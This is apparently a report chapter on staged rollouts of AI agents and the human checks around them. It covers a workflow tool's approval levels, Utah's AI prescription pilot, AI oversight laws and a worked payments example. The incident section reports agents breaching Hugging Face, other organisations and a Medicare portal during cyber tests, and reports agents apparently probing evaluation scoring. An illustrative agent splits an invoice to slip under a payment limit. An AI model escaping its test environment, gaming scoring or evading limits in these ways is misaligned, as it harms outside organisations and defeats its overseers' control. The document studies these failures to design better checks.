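Staff also need to understand the work well enough to judge the cases they receive. In an earlier study of its own workplace, Anthropic found that some employees worried about losing technical skill and becoming less able to supervise Claude's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Hiring more reviewers would relieve it, but the new reviewers would have had less practice writing the code themselves.

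## Case reports of staged rollouts and of incidents

Usage records show which checks people keep up on average, but case reports are more useful for learning why an organisation kept one check and dropped another. In three of the six cases below, an organisation withheld or withdrew an agent's authority. In the other three, agents got into someone else's computer systems.

Case reports show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how long it lasted and who found it. They can't supply the error rate that the expected-loss rule needs, because organisations publish the incidents they noticed and seldom say how many runs went well. Three breaches might have come from a hundred tests or a million. Case reports also can't show what a different check would have achieved, because nobody can rerun the same events with that check in place.

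### Approval for every workflow at PegasusAI Studio

Many scientific computations consist of hundreds of steps that run on computers shared by several institutions. Pegasus is a system for running these computations, called workflows, and PegasusAI Studio adds AI agents that write the workflows, start them and diagnose their failures. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of authority for the agents. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes for the user to make. At "approve", it makes changes and runs commands itself, but needs the user's confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

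Studio is in live use, mainly by its developers and by collaborators who already knew Pegasus. The default level is "approve", which has different effects for different kinds of action.

| Action | Does the user have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, run records and documentation | No |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data folders | No |
| Running routine commands | Yes, unless the user switches this off |
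| Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder | Always |
| Starting a workflow | Always |

The developers refined these rules after trying out the deployed system. An agent that could write anywhere in the home folder might change its own permission settings, so requiring approval for writes there protects all the other approvals. Users who tire of confirming routine commands can stop, as many Claude Code users have, but they can't remove the check on starting a workflow in the same way.

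The agent also works under the user's own account, with no extra privileges. This limits the damage it can do and leaves a record of whose agent started which job. Software also performs some checks. For example, it stops a run before submission if the workflow needs a shared file system and the computers don't have one.

In one case study, a user and an agent rebuilt the calculations behind the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The first two runs failed. The user asked for a diagnosis, and the agent found from the logs that three of the four required software packages were missing. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the packages, fixed three further problems, tested each package and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages.

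Approval evidently took little time in this case. But under Studio's rules, a person must have started or approved both failed runs, so that check didn't prevent the failures. The request probably didn't show that packages were missing. An automatic check that the packages existed would have been more useful than a more careful human review. The failures wasted only some computing time.

Thareja and colleagues have not moved any of the remaining approvals to autopilot because they lack evidence that the agent can do without them. They say that resubmitting a workflow after a repair might qualify one day. The agent already reads files and edits the user's own project without approval, so it acts within limits for those two classes of action, even though its overall label is "approve".

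To gather the missing evidence, Studio opens a record whenever a run fails. It notes whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they ran the workflow again and how the new run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They can answer that it did, that it partly did, that it didn't help or that they didn't try it. Studio limits how often the question appears, so that people don't learn to dismiss it. When the paper was written, no answers had been collected for evaluation.

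Asking after the new run has finished is better than counting approvals, since a user may approve a repair that doesn't work. The record still has gaps, because a workflow can finish without errors and produce a wrong weather map. Studio's list of what it records also doesn't include whether the user altered the agent's repair before running it. Without that, nobody can work out how often the agent's repairs would have succeeded without the user's changes, except perhaps from conversations that users agreed to let Studio store.

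The four published case studies can't show how often repairs fail. Thareja and colleagues chose them rather than sampling at random, and even four successes in a random sample would be compatible with a failure rate of about 50%. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1% of repairs fail would take about 300 repairs without a failure. A facility with many users might collect that many, but Studio would have to attract users who know less about Pegasus than its developers do, since experts may ask for easier repairs or describe the problem better.

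The team added one check after a test in which a step that normally takes seconds occupied a computer for forty minutes while the user's screen showed no failure. Studio now flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times as long as usual. This makes live monitoring more practical, because users can look at the flagged steps instead of watching hundreds that are going well.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

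Utah has gone further towards letting an AI system act alone, at least on paper. In a pilot that began in the winter of 2025–26, the state let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional had already written. The state agreed not to enforce the licensing rules that would otherwise prevent this.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system compares the label with Surescripts, a database of prescriptions, and hands the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it escalates the case. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled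 substance. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor, so one human check remains even after doctors stop approving each renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms and sets out three phases. The parties signed it in October 2025, although the published copy is still titled a draft. The last column applies the 3/n bound, assuming doctors find no errors.

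| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Highest plausible error rate if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24%, counting all 1,250 patients |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the size of the sample |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system's results every year.

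For phase one, the signed terms refer to the first 250 patients altogether and set no separate number for each class of medication. Press accounts give a different rule. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relies on Politico and reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class before the system handles that class alone. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* repeats this. The parties may amend the terms in writing, so a later change is possible.

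Becker's counts 190 medicines on the permitted list, so if each of the first 250 patients renewed one medicine, doctors would review each medicine 1.3 times on average. The list includes both melatonin, a sleep aid, and apixaban, a blood thinner. If 30 of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners and doctors found no errors, up to 10% of blood-thinner renewals could still be wrong. A company that promoted the whole list together would make the same mistake the wholesaler would make by counting correct ledger entries towards permission to change bank details. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals in each class and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for each class.

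Even these bounds are too optimistic given the actual results. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

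Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want to know more before approving about 65 of them. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a record that includes such cases. If doctors had wanted to know more about 23 of 250 renewals, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate would be about 6% to 13%.

Not all 65 questioned renewals would be mistakes, since a doctor might look at the laboratory result and renew the medicine anyway. In phase one, she asks before the patient gets more of the drug, but in phase two she asks only afterwards. In phase three, a random sample of 5–10% would include only about three to seven of the 65. If the 65 turn out to have something in common, such as an overdue blood test, Utah could keep requiring a doctor's approval first for the kinds of renewal that doctors question most and let the rest move to phase two.

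The 91% also measures agreement based on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention that her kidneys are failing, the doctor who reads the AI's notes may miss it too. The Surescripts comparison is independent evidence about the prescription, but not about the patient's current health. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's electronic health record from a doctor she sees in person. Such a record would let a reviewer check the AI's information against an independent source, much like the wholesaler's telephone call to a supplier.

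The agreement specifies how many patients each phase covers and what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI. But it sets no pass mark, so readers of the published terms can't tell whether 91% agreement is enough to stop requiring approval before issue. In April the state said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before each move to the next phase. That wording lets regulators hold the system back, but it also lets them advance it on a weak record.

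By then, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had called for the arrangement's immediate suspension in a 20 April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch, and warned that people who keep refilling a medicine without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The full board later ratified the letter unanimously, according to minutes on the State of Utah website.

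Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one. If the doctors catch what they should, that is a fair reply to the request for an immediate halt, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which doctors would review fewer patients' cases. Public Citizen raises that objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review could become "episodic rather than continuous". Episodic review isn't necessarily worse, as the arithmetic for frequent, low-harm errors shows, but some of the medicines on this list can do serious harm.

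In a commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello also warns that once an AI system is in place, its vendor may change it substantially without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes. The system that acts alone in phase three could therefore differ from the one whose work doctors checked in phase one, which would make the phase one record weaker evidence of how the system performs.

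About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page still listed the pilot in phase one, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Few patients want to deceive the system, so hundreds of honest requests are little evidence of how well it handles those who do.

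HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by November Utah had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list. The state thus withdrew the system's authority for one class of action, while its other renewals could continue.

Utah's newer pilots also have more human checks on when an AI is given more authority. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that licensed prescribers will at first review August AI's refills before they reach patients, and only later review them afterwards. Because written approval is required, reaching a certain number of patients isn't enough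 by itself, and somebody has to look at the results and take responsibility for reducing oversight.

A third company, Nolla Health, may prescribe eight acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, prescriptions for the next 400 in weekly batches after they are issued, and at least 10% of prescriptions each month after that. If all 100 early prescriptions are correct, the true error rate could still be 3%. That would be alarming for blood thinners, but these creams usually cause only redness, dryness and peeling as side effects, so a smaller sample is defensible. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is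 also using outside evaluators. These changes respond to some of the complaints about Doctronic, but the newer pilots only began in October, so it is too early to know whether outsiders will judge them more strictly.

### OpenAI withdraws a model and brings it back

OpenAI had to reverse a rollout after its tests missed a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work for long periods on open-ended problems. The company let some of its staff use the model. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that they gave it mathematical work that led to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Such tasks take too long for anyone to approve each step, so the model presumably acted within limits.

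The model had gone through OpenAI's usual tests, but during this limited use staff saw it fail in ways the tests had not covered. OpenAI then paused access. Because the model works on a problem for so long, it has more opportunities to take actions its users don't want. An hour-long test may end before such an action occurs.

Before OpenAI restored limited access, it built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it, and added software that monitors the whole sequence of actions. The company now asks "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed.

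The wholesaler could need such a check for its payments. Suppose the accounts agent may pay up to £5,000 without asking, and it splits a £12,000 invoice into three payments of £4,000, sent on different days. A check that looks at one payment at a time would allow all three, because each is within the limit. Software that added up payments for the same invoice would escalate the second, which would bring the total to £8,000.

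OpenAI reports that when the model improved on the tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This is encouraging, since many test results don't carry over to real use as well. But OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Tests based on past failures also don't help with kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

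The order of events is evidence for keeping a stage of limited exposure between testing and wide release, because a small group found the failures while OpenAI could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it. The case also shows that a company may need more than a switch that lowers an agent's permissions. Shajari's trading prototype restored its agent's previous authority as soon as the market calmed down, because the old test results applied again. But OpenAI's old tests had missed the problem, so it needed new ones before it could justify restoring access.

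### Agents that broke into real systems

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them isolated. Having a person approve each action would defeat the purpose of such a test, so the company depends on the limits of the test environment to keep the attacks away from real targets.

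Those limits failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

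The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, which was running the test, traced it to its own agents.

One person could not have read all 70,000 of the agents' messages as they appeared, because at half a minute each that would take about 580 hours. But if the agents are supposed to be isolated, they should exchange no messages at all. Software could alert a person to the first one, and that person could stop the test without judging whether the message was harmful. The same approach would work for connections to the outside. Automatically checking for hostile commands isn't much use when the agents have been told to attack something, but a list of permitted targets is short and easy to compare with what they contact.

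OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) and OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the pause. A pause gives people time to add checks, but it isn't a check itself, because the same failure can happen when training resumes.

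On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem with its own tests. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Staff had classified the work as testing, but it was as exposed as a live deployment. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

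Neither case shows how often tests escape their limits, because neither report includes the number that stayed within them. Both companies were also testing how well unusually capable agents could attack computers. An accounts agent that misreads invoices is far less likely to break into a bank. But the wholesaler could make the same kind of configuration mistake by connecting the test agent to the real payment tool.

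Someone who did not set up the test environment should therefore try to get out of it before the agent starts. At the wholesaler, a clerk could ask the test agent to pay £1 to the company's own second account. If the money arrives, the environment isn't closed. She should repeat this check whenever someone changes the agent's tools or logins, since Anthropic's problem had existed for several months before the disclosure. During the test, a named person should receive the alerts and have authority to stop the run without asking the team that wants its results.

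The third incident shows why that person also needs to know whom to call. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the entry in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later and more than ten weeks after the entry itself.

A short warning from OpenAI, followed later by a full account, would have given the system's owner more time to change passwords, save its logs and check whether anyone's records were affected. Some of those logs may no longer exist after ten weeks. OpenAI may reasonably have wanted to establish the facts before it contacted a government, but it could have sent the warning without finishing its investigation any sooner.

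Later in September, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India said a separate training incident on 20 September triggered it. This evidence is not enough to attribute the pause to the Medicare incident, and the pause did not shorten the delay in reporting.

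The wholesaler should write its contact list before the first test. The list should include the bank, the suppliers whose data the agent can see, the agent's provider and whoever handles data breaches. Each entry should name the person who makes the call and the deadline for making it. If a test payment reaches a real supplier on a Friday evening, the clerk who notices it shouldn't have to wait until Monday for permission to ring the bank.

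## What laws and regulators require people to check

The wholesaler can choose most of its checks by comparing their cost with the losses they prevent. But the law requires a person to be involved in a few decisions, however good the agent's record is. Other rules require more human involvement as the risk grows, and leave the company to work out how much. Suppose the wholesaler, which keeps its books in pounds, also has a branch in Dublin and a warehouse in California, so that EU and Californian rules cover part of its work.

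The company must carry out any check the law requires, but the requirement isn't evidence that the check prevents harm. The company would still have to measure that itself.

### Decisions that always need a person

The most demanding of these rules is Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people, each trained, competent and authorised for the task, have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences, according to the Act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator.

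The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is significant because a false match by the police or border guards can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer adds less if they can see that the first has already said yes. If each reviewer caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would catch 84%. If each caught only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would catch about 25%. The organisation would have to keep both reviewers however accurate past matches had been.

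The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has a rule that applies to many more companies. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suppose a sole trader asks the Dublin branch for credit and the agent refuses because of her payment history. The GDPR protects her because she is a person rather than a company, and the refusal may well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. An error such as booking her delivery charge to the wrong account probably isn't significant enough.

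*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions to the rule that a person must take part before the branch refuses credit: the applicant has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the company must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision. When an exception applies, the agent can therefore refuse credit by itself, and a person looks at the case afterwards only if the applicant asks.

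Article 22 may apply even when the agent only advises. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. That case concerned an outside agency, but by the same reasoning, a Dublin clerk who accepted the agent's score nearly every time might not count as making the decision.

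The article may also change. The European Commission has proposed an amendment that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the amendment in March. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the negotiations finish.

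Under California's new law, an employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS" when deciding to discipline or dismiss an employee (statute reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947*, 2026). An ADS, or automated decision system, is software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. Spam filters and calculators don't count. The law doesn't require human review of decisions about hiring, pay or promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

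An employer that relies primarily on the software's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and must give her a human contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her.

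Suppose an agent at the Californian warehouse recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner shows that she packs too few orders. Her supervisor might know that the scanner has been failing to record every third order. Interviewing him would count as corroboration, and would probably save her job. But the statute also accepts corroboration from the data that produced the recommendation. A manager who looked only at the scanner's figures would find that they matched the recommendation, because the agent had based it on them. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) says the law is meant to prevent abuses, and to do that the manager needs to look at evidence the software didn't have.

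The law doesn't apply where a collective bargaining agreement explicitly waives it and otherwise protects workers from algorithmic management, or where federal law or a federal contract on aircraft development or defence makes the software reasonably necessary. The statute also doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes. Earlier versions of the bill required a notice whenever software assisted in the decision, so the final wording gives employers more room to argue that their software played a minor part.

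However, once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system's output or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages. The warehouse should therefore record what the manager examined before the dismissal, because a note written months later would be much less convincing.

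### Rules that scale the check to the risk

The rest of Article 14 applies to every AI system the Act classifies as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems for critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but one that scores sole traders' creditworthiness probably is.

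Under paragraphs 1 and 2, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under paragraph 4, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, although this awareness doesn't necessarily make them better at catching errors.

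These four paragraphs don't require a person to approve each action. An agent could decide on credit within limits if its overseers could watch it, reverse its refusals and stop it. Under the expected-loss rule, a good record makes a check less valuable, so the company removes approvals and gives the agent more autonomy. But paragraph 3 calls for oversight to match that greater autonomy. The company can satisfy both only if it replaces the approvals it removes with other checks, such as tighter limits and an audit of each week's refusals.

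Article 14 mostly binds the provider, while Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may be the hardest of these to supply. A credit clerk who has to explain to her manager each time she overrides the agent, but not when she agrees with it, will learn to agree. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The branch should also consult the provider before giving more authority to an agent it bought to give advice, since the provider may have designed the oversight measures only for that use.

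An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, so none of them is compulsory yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

How an authority would test whether oversight is effective is also an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in an afternoon that the Dublin branch has a stop button and a trained clerk. Someone would have to plant unjustified refusals, as with the dummy payments, to find out whether the clerk notices them.

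Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation wrote guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Besides the limits and approval checkpoints described earlier, the framework distinguishes between settings, particularly those where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026). For example, if the wholesaler's agent negotiates prices with a supplier's agent, the finance manager can approve her own agent's offer, but she can't tell from the conversation whether anyone at the supplier authorised the reply.

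The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, urges financial institutions in its AI risk guidelines to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detailed guidance on how to authorise and record an agent's actions and when to escalate them to a person. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes both in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*.

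Pan would reserve human judgement for cases such as a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while fees for using the AI model made up 20–25%. On those figures, halving the reviews would cut those costs by more than a third. The figures cover only one agent, and Pan has an interest in fewer reviews because his company sells software to businesses that build agents. But he also argues that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. A bank could collect this evidence by recording what each reviewer changed.

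### A playbook for granting authority

The World Economic Forum's playbook goes into the most detail on how an agent should gain authority, though it is neither law nor a regulator's guidance. The Forum published it in May 2026 with Capgemini, a consultancy. The playbook's central tool is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow, so an agent used in two workflows needs two authorisations.

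The company first describes the agent's job, its data, its permissions and the software that will enforce them. It then lists in a register every "consequential event", meaning an output with significant legal, financial, security or similar effects. Each entry states why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate it. For the wholesaler, the entry for a change of bank details would name the clerk who telephones the supplier and the manager she turns to if nobody answers.

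Next, the company tests the agent in a copy of its environment and rehearses pausing it, revoking its access and undoing its work. The manager responsible for the deployment and the one who accepts the risk both sign before the agent goes live. The agent starts with conservative permissions, and any increase in its authority needs new evidence and new signatures. The wholesaler therefore reviews the agent's permissions before each increase, which a fixed list of approvals would not ensure.

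The playbook also limits an agent called by another agent to actions that both have permission to take. If the wholesaler's invoice-reading agent, which is not allowed to pay anyone, passes a request to the wholesaler's payment agent, the payment agent cannot pay in response. A forger who hid a payment instruction in an invoice would then get no money, even if both agents tried to follow it.

The Forum recognises that people may not be able to evaluate complex actions and that frequent checkpoints can become routine. It recommends rotating approvers, setting time limits that suit the agent's speed, and regularly testing approvers on cases with known answers. At scale, it allows fixed software rules to replace people at some checkpoints. Its recommendations come from working groups, workshops and interviews, and it doesn't report whether companies that follow them have fewer accidents. It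 leaves each company to decide how much evidence a promotion needs. The 3/n rule would be a reasonable starting point for that decision.

None of these rules or guides uses the four deployment stages, but each bears on some stages more than others.

| Rule or guidance | Stage it mainly affects | Human check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Advise | Two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Law, applies from December 2027 |
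| GDPR, Article 22 | Act within limits, and sometimes advise | A person decides or, under some exceptions, reviews on request | Law, in force |
| California's SB 947 | Advise | A person corroborates before discipline or dismissal | Law, applies from July 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Design and testing, for use at every live stage | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
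| AI Act, Article 26 | Every live stage | Competent people with authority oversee the system | Law, same dates |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Before and during action | People set limits and approve at checkpoints | Guidance |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Both acting stages | People handle escalated actions, in proportion to risk | Regulator's guidance |
| World Economic Forum | Every move between stages | Named people authorise each increase in authority | Voluntary playbook |

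A company can't avoid these rules just by keeping an agent at a low permission level. The Californian law and Article 14(5) both apply to systems that only recommend, because a recommendation can lead to someone losing a job or being arrested. Complying with the rules also won't protect the wholesaler from its largest risk, because none of the laws in the table specifically requires anyone to telephone a supplier before changing its bank details.

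### Whether people can do what the rules require

Ben Green compared 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight that these policies assign to them. Worse, having a human reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable, so an institution adopts software it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

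Green proposes that the institution should first have to justify automating the decision, then show evidence that its proposed oversight works. At the Californian warehouse, the company would have to explain why software should recommend dismissals. It would then test its managers with invented cases, some based on faulty scanner data. If the managers upheld most of the bad recommendations, the company could not count their review as a safeguard.

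Green wrote about governments, before companies had agents that could act through tools. Later experiments with coding agents mostly support him, but people's success varied widely with the task, which is a reason to test each important check separately. Testing every minor check would cost more than it saved, but a company that dismisses people on an agent's advice can afford to test a few managers. The rules above mostly require evidence about the system or qualifications from the reviewer, and they don't set a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

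One reply to Green is that a required human decision has purposes besides catching errors. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, connects the article with human dignity because it protects people from becoming mere objects of a machine's decision. On this view, the sole trader deserves to have a person consider her case even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. Another purpose is accountability, because, as the World Economic Forum points out, an agent has no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to lose, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. Pan accepts that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

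The right to contest can also improve accuracy. Suppose the Dublin agent refuses credit to 200 sole traders in a year, and 20 of the refusals are wrong. If half of those 20 people object, and a tenth of the other 180 do, a reviewer receives 28 cases, 10 of which are wrong. That is more than a third, compared with a tenth of all refusals. The reviewer also hears from the applicants, who may know that a missed payment on their record belongs to someone with the same name. But the ten wrongly refused people who never object get no help, so the branch would still need to audit refusals that nobody contested.

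These purposes justify keeping a human reviewer even when the expected-loss rule would remove her, but only if she considers each decision. If a manager approves a dismissal in half a minute and can't explain it, the worker has a name on the notice to blame but no real chance of changing the decision. The company should measure whether the reviewer can give reasons, whether she considers what the affected person tells her, and how often she changes the result. If the Dublin reviewer hears 28 objections in a year and upholds every refusal, a colleague should decide a few of the same cases without seeing the agent's answer or hers.

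## Mapping checks to stages: a worked example

The wholesaler now has to decide who checks what at each stage of the rollout. The ratings, limits and deadlines in the map below are invented, but another company could follow the same steps with its own figures.

### Rating the four action classes

The company rates each action class by whether anyone can reverse the action, what else an error affects, how much one error might cost, and whether a person can verify the result from a source the agent didn't produce.

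| Action class | Can anyone reverse it? | What else an error affects | Loss from one error | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Yes, by reading the invoice again | The ledger entry and the payment | A few minutes' work, if someone notices before payment | The invoice |
| Editing ledger entries | Yes, until the accounts close | The month's accounts | About £20 of staff time | The invoice and the order |
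| Paying known suppliers | Only if the supplier cooperates | One supplier and the bank balance | About £2,000 | The order and the delivery note |
| Changing bank details | The entry, yes; payments already sent, rarely | Every later payment to that supplier | Up to £200,000 | A call to a number the company has held for years |

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, combines similar ratings in a fixed table. If a task is well defined and easy to verify, and the AI has a long, good record at it, the table allows periodic audits when an error would do little harm, regular sampling when it would do moderate harm, and full review when it would do serious harm.

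The wholesaler's payments range from £90 for stationery to tens of thousands of pounds for stock, so a single rating doesn't fit them all. The company splits the class at £5,000 and still requires approval for anything larger. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates, but the difference in possible losses justifies the split.

None of the laws discussed earlier requires a person to approve any of these four actions, though the company would need to add a fifth class if the agent began refusing credit to sole traders. The approval floor covers changes to bank details. The company also adds changes to the agent's own permissions and to suppliers' telephone numbers, since a forger could use a false number to intercept the clerk's call.

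### Four stages by four action classes

Each cell in the table below names the check, the person responsible, the evidence they see and what happens if nobody responds. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends setting a time limit for each approval, asking a second reviewer if the first doesn't answer, and normally blocking the action if nobody does. The table follows this advice and never treats a missing response as approval.

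| Action class | Test | Advise | Act with approval | Act within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
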